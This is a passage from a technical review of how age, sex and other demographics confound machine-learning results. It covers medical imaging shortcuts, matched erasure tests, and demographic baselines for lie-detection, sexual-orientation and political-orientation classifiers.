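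The groups must also be narrow enough. Within a band from 45 to 65, patients may still be older than controls, and the shuffle removes that difference along with the real signs of disease. When the team split age into two bands, the shuffled scores were clearly lower, so the test missed part of the age effect. Four bands gave slightly higher scores than three, and a fifth made no further difference. Narrower bands also have a drawback, because shuffling does not change a group that contains only patients or only controls.

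### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each person counts. Of the voice company's 200 people, 110 are over 60 and half are ill. If age and illness were unrelated, there would be 55 patients and 55 volunteers over 60, and 45 of each among the rest. Dividing these numbers by the real ones gives the weights:

| Group | Real number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 60 | 90 | 55 | 0.61 |
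| Patients 60 or under | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Volunteers over 60 | 20 | 55 | 2.75 |
| Volunteers 60 or under | 80 | 45 | 0.56 |

The company can apply the weights in training, so that errors on younger patients count more, or in testing, to each patient-volunteer pair in the AUC. Rao and colleagues derive the training version and state its main assumption, which is that people in the sample resemble people of the same age and diagnosis in the population where the model will be used. If the ten younger patients all had unusually severe symptoms, the weights would magnify the resulting error.

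Weighting keeps everyone, but unequal weights make the results less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. It is about 42 for the patients and 57 for the volunteers. Together that is equivalent to about 99 people, compared with the 60 left after matching, but ten patients now account for 45% of the patients' total weight.

When there are several attributes, researchers usually estimate the weights with a model that predicts illness from them. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did this on the walking data with logistic regression, then checked the result with restricted permutation. The shuffled scores moved closer to 0.5 but stayed clearly above it, so the weights had not removed the confounding. On a matched subset, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5 but varied more, because the test set had fewer people.

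### Adjusting for demographics after prediction

Another method, from Dinga and colleagues, leaves both the people and the model unchanged. Researchers fit three regressions of the diagnosis in the test set, one on the attributes, one on the model's predictions, and one on both. Suppose age explains 30% of the variation in diagnosis, the voice network's predictions explain 35%, and the two together explain 45%. The predictions then add 15 percentage points beyond age, age adds 10 beyond the predictions, and the remaining 20 are shared. The shared part may arise because the network detects age in the voice, or because it detects signs of disease that are more common in older people.

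In *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* (2021), Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues used this method on heart scans from 42 patients with high blood pressure in the lungs and 40 controls. The patients were older and heavier than the controls. Of the four confounders examined, age explained the most, but the predictions still explained a large part of what age did not. Adding the predictions gave a p-value of 0.0099 for every confounder and model, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

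This method assumes that the regression describes the effect of age correctly. If risk rises steeply after 70 but the regression allows only a steady increase, a network that recognises very old people will seem to add information beyond age. Priya and colleagues also tested each confounder separately, because each test fold held only about 16 people. Their predictions could therefore have added information to age alone and to body mass index alone, but less to the two combined.

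### Can matching remove real signal?

A low score after matching may mean that the matching removed a real sign of disease. A cough can be a symptom of COVID-19, so a network that detects coughing has detected something relevant, but matching on coughs stops this from improving its score. The UK researchers accepted this because people can report a cough in a questionnaire, without any audio. Their matched AUC measures what the recording adds for someone who already knows the symptoms. The unmatched result could be more relevant for a system that monitors people who can't or won't answer questions, if the test set resembled those people.

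Matching on a consequence of the disease can create a false association. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of hospital patients, each admitted for one of two diseases. Among them, people without the first disease are more likely to have the second, even if the two are unrelated outside the hospital. Age and sex don't raise this problem in the same way, because illness doesn't change them. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, warn against adjusting for every available variable and propose using restricted permutation to measure the bias first.

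Matching also changes the mix of patients. A tenth of the voice company's patients are 60 or under, but a third of its matched patients are. If the disease is milder in younger people, the network's score will fall even if it never used age. Scoring each stratum separately can show whether this happened. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers calculated the AUC for 88 combinations of age, gender, symptoms and recruitment channel. For 84 of them, the confidence interval included 0.62, so the low overall score did not come from a few difficult groups.

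Balancing groups by age and sex can make them differ in other ways. *Comparator Loss* (2025), a study of speech-based health monitoring with 1,589 speakers, balanced three groups by age and sex: healthy people, people whose condition did not yet audibly affect their speech, and people whose speech it did affect. Getting enough healthy speakers of the right ages required including purpose-made recordings of volunteers. The healthy group therefore had more recordings made under controlled conditions than the other two, and a network could have used the sound of the room to tell the groups apart.

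## When a model relies on age or sex, is that a shortcut or real biology?

A model can rely on a patient's age or sex only if its input reveals them, and medical images reveal both. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to identify personal attributes from chest X-rays. In two large public collections, the networks recognised sex almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and identified patients older than about 60 with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95. In a smaller hospital dataset, they recognised obesity with an AUC of 0.91. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) recovered sex and race from brain scans in three research collections.

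Models' ability to detect race is more surprising, because doctors can't see it in a scan. *Drop the shortcuts* cites a result by Gichoya and colleagues, whose network recognised patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, encodes race better than radiologists can identify it.

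To measure whether a trained network encodes age or sex, researchers usually freeze the network and fit a simple new model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. A network can encode an attribute without using it for diagnosis, so *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, treats a successful prediction only as a sign of where to test whether the diagnosis depends on that attribute.

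### Recovering one attribute through another

A network that seems to detect an attribute may be detecting something associated with it. Jabbour and colleagues' network predicted from an X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Ranking the same patients by age also gave an AUC of 0.70, so the network may have relied only on signs of age in the image.

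Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, examined this question for race, using heart ultrasound videos from two Californian hospitals, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Stanford recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

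The team then built datasets in which it controlled how strongly race was linked to sex. At a setting of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The team did the same with age. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the setting. When the link was complete, the race model scored about as well as a model trained to recognise sex or age. Changing the racial mix had little effect on how well sex and age could be recognised, with AUCs staying between 0.80 and 0.84.

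Such a rise can occur only if the test videos are similarly skewed. In a balanced test set, a network that had learned to recognise only sex would score 0.5 for race.

The experiment shows that a model can appear to recognise race when it is recognising sex, but sex explains little of the result in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so sex alone distinguishes the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. Matching on sex lowered the AUC for recognising White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. Other illnesses are a more plausible explanation, because a logistic regression on patients' recorded diagnoses, without any video, separated White from other patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the network. Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to chest X-rays, from which other teams have predicted race much more accurately.

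### Asking a chatbot to guess

A model's failure to guess a patient's age or sex is weak evidence that it doesn't use them. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) showed X-rays of 65 broken hands to four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked in a single prompt for the type of fracture, if any, and the patient's age and sex. The models missed the age by 13 to 18 years on average. They got the sex right 49% to 63% of the time, less than the 69% they would have scored by always answering "male". The team calls this a negative control and concludes that visual cues to age and sex did not drive the diagnoses.

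The test can't support that conclusion. A model's stated guess is a poor measure of what its internal features contain, and the public web interfaces the team used give no access to those features. More importantly, every patient had a fracture, so neither age nor sex could have predicted whether there was one. Only the type of fracture varied, and the study has no demographic-only baseline for that. Always answering "finger fracture" would have been right for 46% of the patients, which is better than two of the four models did.

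Güler and colleagues also report that the demographic guesses did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. But ranking the four models by age error gives the same order as ranking them by diagnostic accuracy. This match would happen by chance one time in 24, and a stronger model may be better at both tasks, so the match doesn't prove that the models use a shortcut.

### Training on skewed data

Researchers can find out more by changing what a model learns and seeing how its diagnoses change. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to detect heart failure or pneumonia on data in which the diagnosis coincided perfectly with one attribute, as if all the women were ill and all the men healthy. They then tested the networks on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. With sex as the attribute, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on unskewed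 data. For pneumonia, it was 0.53 instead of 0.78 in one public collection and 0.63 instead of 0.82 in the other.

In such training data, the labels "ill" and "female" are identical, so a network can fit the data by learning either one, and sex is easier to learn. A demographic-only baseline would have an AUC of 1 on these data. The experiment therefore shows that networks use a shortcut when it is easy to learn and predicts the label perfectly, but not how much they would rely on a weaker one.

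Limiting what the network could learn from the skewed data helped. The team first trained a network on other chest X-rays, ending with pneumonia cases without this skew. It then trained only the last layer on the skewed heart-failure data. When age was the skewed attribute, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

Achara and colleagues used less extreme skews for Alzheimer's disease. In one training set, one sex was over-represented among the patients and the other among the healthy participants, and the test set had the opposite pattern. Detection became clearly worse. A similar experiment with race produced a smaller drop, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong skew. Because the test sets reversed the pattern instead of removing it, these drops are larger than a balanced test set would show.

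The team also checked whether the skewed models relied on the brain regions that sex and race classifiers use. It ranked the regions by their importance to each model, subtracted the ranks of an unskewed diagnostic model, and correlated the skewed models' results with those of the classifiers. For one type of network, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for the two sex skews and 0.32 for race. The subtraction inflates these figures, because subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated lists makes them correlate, at about 0.5 if all three sets of numbers have equal variance. In a permutation test that accounted for this, only three of the six correlations across two types of network were statistically significant.

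### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Shortcut testing (ShorT), developed by Brown and colleagues, gradually varies how much information about age a network's features carry. The network has two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share the same internal features. During training, the researchers can strengthen the age output's influence, so that the features carry more information about age, or reverse it, so that training removes this information. They trained 125 networks across 25 settings and measured how accurately a probe could recover age from each network and how much its rates of missed cases and false alarms changed with patients' age. If networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the researchers take this as a sign of a shortcut.

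The team applied ShorT to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the original X-ray collection, patients with effusion were only three years older on average than those without it. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.22, weak but statistically significant. When the team dropped some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. In a version of the collection with balanced ages, the correlation was not significant.

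The same experiment shows why encoding alone is a poor guide. In two groups of networks that encoded age equally well (a probe could recover it to within about nine years), error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the widened gap. Age was a useful clue only in the second group's training data.

The team also used ShorT to conclude that reliance on age did not explain its acne classifier's errors, although patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others. The evidence that acne differs from effusion in this respect is weak. The correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07) for acne and 0.22 (p = 0.02) for effusion, so the two are nearly the same size, even though only the one for effusion is statistically significant. In a test on enlarged hearts, the networks that encoded race more strongly were clearly less fair, and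 some of the fairer ones were just as accurate as the original.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much stronger correlations in a larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on one collection of chest X-rays, using six training methods and many settings, and measured the gap between groups in how often the networks missed disease. This gap was as large as 30 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. For networks that decide whether an X-ray is normal, the correlation between age encoding and the gap was 0.82. For four other combinations of finding and attribute, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.81.

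These results fit with those of Brown and colleagues, because the MIT group compared networks trained on the same dataset. Stronger encoding may well be a warning sign within one dataset, but the link between age and diagnosis can matter far more between datasets. The correlations are also only indirect evidence that a network uses the attributes it encodes, since a training setting could increase both encoding and unfairness without one causing the other.

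### The matched erasure test

A model that depends on features related to age may be treating old people as ill because most of the patients in its training data were old. But some diseases also change the body in ways that resemble ageing. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and changes the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye. Ageing changes the disc too. Because of this overlap, removing the signs of age from the features would also remove some signs of the disease.

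In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, published in November 2026, Ritvij Sharma proposes a test to separate the two. It has five steps:

1. Run each image through a foundation model and record its internal features, a list of hundreds of numbers. Train a logistic regression on them to predict the disease, and measure its AUC.
2. Average the features of men and women separately. The difference between the two averages is the "sex direction". Find an age direction in the same way from people over and under 60. Remove both directions from every image's features, retrain the classifier, and record how much AUC it loses.
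3. Pair each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, and repeat the first two steps on these pairs.
4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients, so that the directions mean nothing, and erase again. The average loss shows what it costs to remove two arbitrary directions.
5. Subtract this from the loss in step 3, and average the result over 20 different sets of pairs.

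excess loss = AUC lost on matched pairs − average AUC lost after shuffling

A shortcut doesn't help the model within matched pairs, so removing the two directions there should reduce performance no more than removing shuffled ones. Overlap is a property of the images, so if the model relies on overlapping features, removing the two directions should still reduce performance more than removing shuffled ones.

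Sharma ran the test with three foundation models for each task. Two tasks used photographs of the retina and two used chest X-rays:

| Task | AUC lost on everyone | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA dataset | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K dataset | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
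| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Pleural effusion | 0.013 to 0.022 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

The effect was largest in PAPILA, a small dataset whose healthy participants are younger than its glaucoma patients. Erasure lowered AUC by up to 0.09 across all participants but had no detectable effect on 79 pairs matched for age. On these pairs, age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.44, while the classifiers scored 0.72 to 0.80. The features therefore contain signs of glaucoma apart from age, but the classifiers also used age on the full dataset.

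The amount of age information a model encoded did not predict how much its classifier depended on age. In PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded less age information than RETFound, a model trained on retinal images, yet erasing that information reduced its classifier's performance more (0.090 against 0.057).

Matching on age alone would have given the wrong answer for one model on ODIR-5K and all three on enlarged hearts. In these four cases, an excess loss remained in at least 18 of the 20 sets of age-matched pairs, which looked like overlap. The excess loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. After matching on age alone, the patients and controls still differed in their share of men, and the chest X-ray features reveal sex almost perfectly. PAPILA was too small to match on both age and sex.

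### How much overlap could the test miss?

Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger controls for ODIR-5K widened the age gap between patients and controls from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, this nearly doubled the loss on everyone, from 0.030 to 0.058, but hardly changed the excess loss on age-matched pairs. This is the correct result, because the added link between age and glaucoma was artificial.

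Invented diseases with no link to age or sex never produced a false finding of overlap. An invented disease that depended partly on true age did so in three of six trials with DINOv2, with excess losses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats any excess loss smaller than 0.005 as undetectable.

To plant a real overlap, Sharma shifted the features of ill patients along the age direction, so that they resembled those of older patients, whatever the patients' actual age. The test detected this easily on chest X-rays. On ODIR-5K, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.004, which is within the undetectable range. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess loss of only 0.007, although erasure then caused a loss of 0.125 across all patients. After erasure, the classifier recovered much of the lost information from other features correlated with age.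 The test entirely missed a different kind of planted overlap.

A near-zero excess loss is therefore good evidence that the original loss came from the link between demographics and diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that the disease looks different from ageing. The 0.005 limit comes from experiments with larger datasets, so the limit for PAPILA's 79 pairs is probably worse.

The verdict can also be hard to apply when the effect is small. In ODIR-5K, a baseline using age and sex predicts cataract with an AUC of 0.725. On age-matched pairs, this baseline fell to chance while the image classifiers still scored about 0.96, and Sharma describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut. But erasure lowered the classifiers' AUC by a statistically significant 0.010 to 0.012 on the full group, and this drop disappeared on the matched pairs. The test's rule counts that pattern as a shortcut,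 although the classifiers relied on it very little.

Erasing two directions does not remove all information about age. Linear probes could no longer recover age from the erased features, but a small neural network often could, and for RETFound on ODIR-5K it did so almost as well as before the erasure. Further training can also strengthen a shortcut without changing the AUC. When Sharma adapted RETFound to PAPILA, the AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

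Erasing demographic information can also affect fairness. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed linearly recoverable information about age, sex and race from chest X-ray features. Age groups then differed less in how often the models called ill patients healthy, so the diagnoses had depended partly on the erased information.

### Should a diagnostic model use age?

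Sharma's test counts any benefit from the link between age and diagnosis as a shortcut, even if the link would also hold among a clinic's future patients. Researchers disagree about whether a model should use such a link.

The argument for letting a model use age and sex is that they are real risk factors. Suppose a disease affects 10% of 70-year-olds and 1% of 30-year-olds, and a shadow on a scan is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones, at either age. A 70-year-old with the shadow has a 31% chance of being ill, and a 30-year-old with the same shadow has a 4% chance. A model that ignored age would have to give both patients the same figure. The MIT group's 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, argues that where an attribute directly causes a disease, a model's reliance on it should match the size of the true effect instead of being zero.

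Removing age can make a model worse. In the original effusion data, Brown and colleagues found that weaker age encoding made networks slightly fairer but less accurate. The MIT group found that when networks missed disease at similar rates in different age groups, the reliability of their predicted probabilities tended to differ more between those groups. A model could then meet a standard of fairness and still harm a patient with a misleading risk estimate.

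One objection is the double counting that misled the simulated doctor in the hip-fracture study. In the example, suppose half of all patients are 70 and half are 30. A doctor who takes the model's figure as a reading of the scan alone, and adjusts it for age again, would arrive at the risks in the last row:

| | Patient aged 70 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the scan | 10% | 1% |
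| Correct risk after the scan | 31% | 4% |
| Risk if the doctor counts age twice | 46% | 0.7% |

The younger patient suffers most, because a 4% risk might justify another test and a 0.7% risk might not. A model can also give too much weight to age itself and too little to more directly predictive clinical evidence, which Brown and colleagues call stereotyping.

The other main objection is that the link may change from place to place. Race, for example, may be linked to a disease through income, and that link can differ between regions and decades. In the preprint, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there, but on X-rays from Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, the networks that encoded demographics least had smaller fairness gaps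 at new sites than those that had been fairest at the original site.

The two positions differ less when applied to a specific use. If the link between age and the disease holds among the people a model will be used on, and nobody adjusts for age afterwards, using age can improve the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues, whose work is mostly about preventing shortcuts, accept that a link that holds across hospitals can help. Yang and colleagues leave the decision to whoever deploys the model.

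A hospital that has its patients' ages on file can also keep the evidence from the image separate from the evidence from age, by using an image model that depends on age as little as possible and adding age in a combined model fitted to its own patients. Balancing the training data by age is one way to build such an image model. For effusion, networks trained on age-balanced data had an average AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 for those trained on the original data, and their error rates varied less with age.

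## What do the baselines show when software judges lies, traits or mood?

A diagnostic model that uses age or sex may be using a real risk factor, but that justification doesn't apply to lie detection. There is no obvious reason why women in court should lie far more often than men, so if they appear to in a collection of courtroom videos, the likely cause is how the videos were chosen.

The Real-life Trial dataset, a standard collection for training lie detectors, has this problem. It contains 121 clips of defendants and witnesses, 61 of them lying and 60 telling the truth. According to *SVC 2026* (2026), the description of a lie-detection contest, the clips come from sources such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias, testimony collected by the Innocence Project and television programmes about crime. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, gives the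 share of lies for each sex, from which the counts follow:

| | Lies | Truths | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 clips of women | 49 | 27 | 64.5% |
| 45 clips of men | 12 | 33 | 26.7% |

A rule that labels every woman a liar and every man truthful is right for 49 + 33 = 82 of the 121 clips, or 67.8%, and has an AUC of 0.68. Always answering "lie" would be right for 50.4%.

The sex rule's accuracy would have been respectable when the dataset was new. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that the dataset's creators achieved 60% to 75% accuracy with hand-coded features, compared with 62% for human observers. The sex rule is more accurate than the observers, although it uses nothing the speakers said or did.

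### A lie detector that has never seen a lie

Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) extended this baseline in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*. They trained a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex from a clip, without giving it the truth and lie labels. On the test clips, they then counted "female" as "lie" and "male" as "truth". This simulates a lie detector that has learned only this shortcut. They compared it with classifiers trained on the real labels.

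| Features and score | Trained on sex | Trained on lies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-annotated facial expressions, accuracy of seven algorithms | 60–65% | 72–78% |
| Movement in the video, accuracy | 64.6% | 57.4% |
| Movement in the video, AUC | 0.593 | 0.693 |

With the movement features, the classifier trained without lie labels had higher accuracy but lower AUC than the one trained to detect lies. With the annotated expressions, the classifier trained to detect lies did better by 9 to 16 percentage points.

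The experiment also shows how well the features predict a speaker's sex. The classifier should be right about whether a speaker is lying 67.8% of the time when it recognises their sex correctly, and 32.2% of the time when it doesn't. A score of 63% therefore implies that it recognised sex correctly in about 87% of clips, if it made mistakes about sex equally often in lies and truths. A classifier trained to detect lies could therefore use sex as a shortcut, though it would not necessarily do so.

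Other teams have published accuracies as high as 99% on the same clips. Mambreyan and colleagues conclude that bias in the datasets can explain such results. A rule based only on sex can label at most 67.8% of the clips correctly, about 38 fewer clips than a classifier with 99% accuracy, so sex alone can't explain the highest accuracies.

Recognising individual speakers could account for the rest. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) counts only 56 people in the clips, 21 women and 35 men, so the average woman appears in 3.6 clips and the average man in 1.3. If a person's clips are split across folds, a classifier can recognise the face and copy the label from another clip. With so few women, most of the link between sex and lying could also come from a few who appear often and usually lie.

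Mambreyan and colleagues also tested leading techniques on a dataset without the sex bias, and the techniques did no better than chance. This is the most damaging result for them, but it doesn't prove that the sex bias caused their earlier success, because the datasets can differ in other ways, such as how much the speakers stood to lose if they weren't believed. A matched subset of the courtroom clips would isolate sex better. Keeping 27 lies and 27 truths from women, and 12 of each from men, would leave 78 clips. With so few clips, a classifier would need an accuracy of about 61% to show that it was better than a coin flip, even if the clips were independent.

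### Has later work controlled for sex?

Some datasets are designed to control for demographics. In the Miami University Deception Detection Database, 80 people each describe someone they like and someone they dislike, once truthfully and once falsely. Because everyone contributes two truths and two lies, sex, age and race can't predict which clips are lies. In Bag-of-Lies, participants chose whether to lie about each picture they described, so men and women could lie at different rates. Mambreyan and colleagues found that this dataset was also biased with respect to sex.

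But the control has not become standard. The 2026 contest still uses Real-life Trial and Bag-of-Lies for training, along with the Miami database and a fourth collection. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tests large language models, some of which also process video and sound, on both Real-life Trial and the Miami database.

The baseline means something slightly different for such models. A model that answers from its general training, without labelled examples from the dataset, has had no chance to learn that most of the women in these clips are lying. The imbalance could still raise its score if it already tended to label women as liars. If the researchers put labelled clips in the prompt or train the model further on them, it can learn the dataset's link between sex and lying like any other classifier.

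### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could tell gay from straight people by their dating-site photographs. From one picture per person, its AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, against 0.61 and 0.54 for human judges. The study used photographs of white Americans, tested men and women separately, and selected groups of similar ages. A baseline using only age, sex and race should therefore have scored close to chance.

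Researchers disagree about what the classifier used instead. Wang and Kosinski argued that much of the signal came from the shape of the face, and that this supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation: gay and straight people groom and photograph themselves differently. The average straight woman in the data seemed to wear eyeshadow, and the average gay man seemed to wear glasses. Straight men may also hold the camera lower, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

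To test the idea, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. They then used the answers to guess which of two women, one lesbian and one straight, was straight. Choosing the one who wears eyeshadow, or flipping a coin if their answers were the same, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost as high as the classifier's 71%. Guessing from height, a physical trait, was right only 51% of the time.

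This baseline uses presentation instead of demographics. It shows that grooming and habits could have produced the classifier's score for women, but not that they did, because the people who answered the survey were not those in the photographs. The essay gives no matching figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 dating photographs from many countries and added a model that received each picture reduced to 5 × 5 pixels:

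| Input, one photograph per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Shape and position of facial features | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

In Leuner's study, photographs reduced to 25 blocks of colour predicted sexual orientation about as well as the shape of the face did. Leuner concludes that the photographs contain plenty of information about orientation, but leaves open how much comes from facial shape and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

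The replication controlled for demographics less well than the original did. The median age in the sample was 26 for straight men and 24 for gay men, so a classifier using age alone would have an estimated AUC of 0.61. Removing a signal of that size from the whole-face model's AUC of 0.68 would leave about 0.65, so age can explain only part of the result. For women, the published table and text are inconsistent about which group was older. Leuner also did not balance the groups by race or country, and skin colour is still visible in a blurred photograph, so it may account for some of the 5 × 5 model's score.

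Two of the cues that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had named mattered little for men. When Leuner made facial hair equally common among gay and straight men, the AUC was 0.67, and doing the same for glasses also gave 0.67. Leuner also ran the models on three pairs of photographs in which the critics had changed their own appearance. Every model gave both pictures of a person the same label, but six photographs are too few to show that presentation is unimportant.

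Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, found stronger evidence that presentation matters. A classifier still predicted orientation above chance when the faces were covered and only a thin border of background remained, and when each photograph was reduced to the brightness of its red, green and blue channels. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, list this study and Leuner's as successful replications. Both replicate the finding that software can predict orientation from dating photographs, but they don't support the biological explanation, because a background has no facial structure.

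The original score is also in dispute. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared. It focused on the step that selected photographs and balanced the groups' ages. When the data were reshuffled and that step was repeated, the AUCs were below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the work and doubted that deliberate ordering of the data was the only possible explanation. The reshuffling could also have produced a score this close to chance by accidentally separating faces from their labels.

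### Political orientation

Age, sex and ethnicity could help more with predicting political orientation, because all three are linked to how Americans vote. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people. A face-recognition network converted each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression used them to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative. Kosinski then recalculated the AUC using only pairs of people of the same gender and ethnicity whose ages differed by at most a year.

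The article gives the age, sex and ethnic makeup of each group, which is enough to roughly estimate the demographic-only baseline. The first column below treats the three attributes as unrelated and divides ethnicity only into white and non-white.

| Sample | Demographics, estimated AUC | Face, all pairs | Face, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dating site | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Canadian dating site | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
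| UK dating site | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| US Facebook | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The face model scores much higher than the estimated demographic baseline, and its score falls by only 0.02 to 0.05 when demographics can't help. On the US dating site, the estimated baseline is 0.57. If demographics were unrelated to the other signals the model uses, removing them should have lowered its score by only about 0.01, but it fell by 0.04. The baseline estimate is probably too low there because it ignores differences among non-white groups.

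Kosinski matched the pairs on attributes that software estimated from the pictures. The software's ethnic labels matched a research assistant's for 88% of faces, so some pairs were mismatched. But the result for Facebook users was similar, at 0.71, when the assistant's labels and self-reported age and gender were used instead.

Kosinski argues that faces in photographs contain many more political cues than age, gender and ethnicity. He does not claim that liberals and conservatives are born with different faces. Head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave an AUC of only 0.59 on Facebook, but he accepts that such changeable features might explain the whole result if they were measured better.

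Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) later tried to remove them in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. They photographed 591 people at a private university, who all wore a black T-shirt, removed make-up and jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and faced the camera with a neutral expression. The outcome was a score from liberal to conservative, so they measured success by the correlation r between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

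| Model | r |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 |
| Face | 0.21 |
| Face, predicting only what demographics leave unexplained | 0.22 |
| Face and demographics combined | 0.31 |

Only gender contributed significantly to the baseline. An r of 0.22 is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.63, and 0.31 to about 0.68.

The third row is evidence that the face model did more than recognise gender, although the first two rows resemble the link between age and voice in screening for Parkinson disease. The team subtracted the part of each person's score that demographics predicted and trained a new face model on the remainder, which was no longer correlated with gender. The new model did just as well. The combined model was also significantly better than demographics alone (p = 0.003).

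If the first face model had fully used both gender and the other cues, it should have reached about 0.31 too. A face shows gender clearly, but with 256 numbers per face and only 591 people, the model evidently did not fully use it.

The study's claim about people is weaker than its claim about the algorithm. The headline correlation for human raters, 0.21, is the highest of 15 results. It comes from averaging 11 raters per face on the 145 faces with enough ratings. The correlation was 0.02 for a single rater and ranged from 0.00 to 0.08 for averages of 13 to 15 raters, which were available for few faces.

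Kosinski and colleagues also applied a version of the face model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party. The correlation was 0.12 among women and 0.10 among men, so gender was not the main source. Pose and grooming vary more in these portraits than in the laboratory photographs the model learned from, but those photographs gave it little opportunity to learn from such differences. The researchers conclude that stable facial features are associated with political orientation, though they acknowledge that small differences in head position may have played some role.

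Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, place this research in the tradition of physiognomy, the attempt to read character from the face. They mainly object to treating accurate predictions as evidence for a causal theory, as Wang and Kosinski did with the prenatal hormone theory. Kosinski and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the link between faces and politics. The way people are treated because of their looks may shape their views, genes or upbringing may affect both face and politics, or a way of life may leave marks on the face. Their experiments don't test these explanations, and a demographic baseline can't help choose between them because it only limits how much of the score age, gender and ethnicity could explain.

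### Depression in Facebook posts

In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used Facebook posts to predict which of 683 people had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* gives their AUC as 0.72 and notes 0.70 is considered the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination. Age and sex alone might pass that threshold in a sample where most of the depressed people were young women and most of the others were older men.

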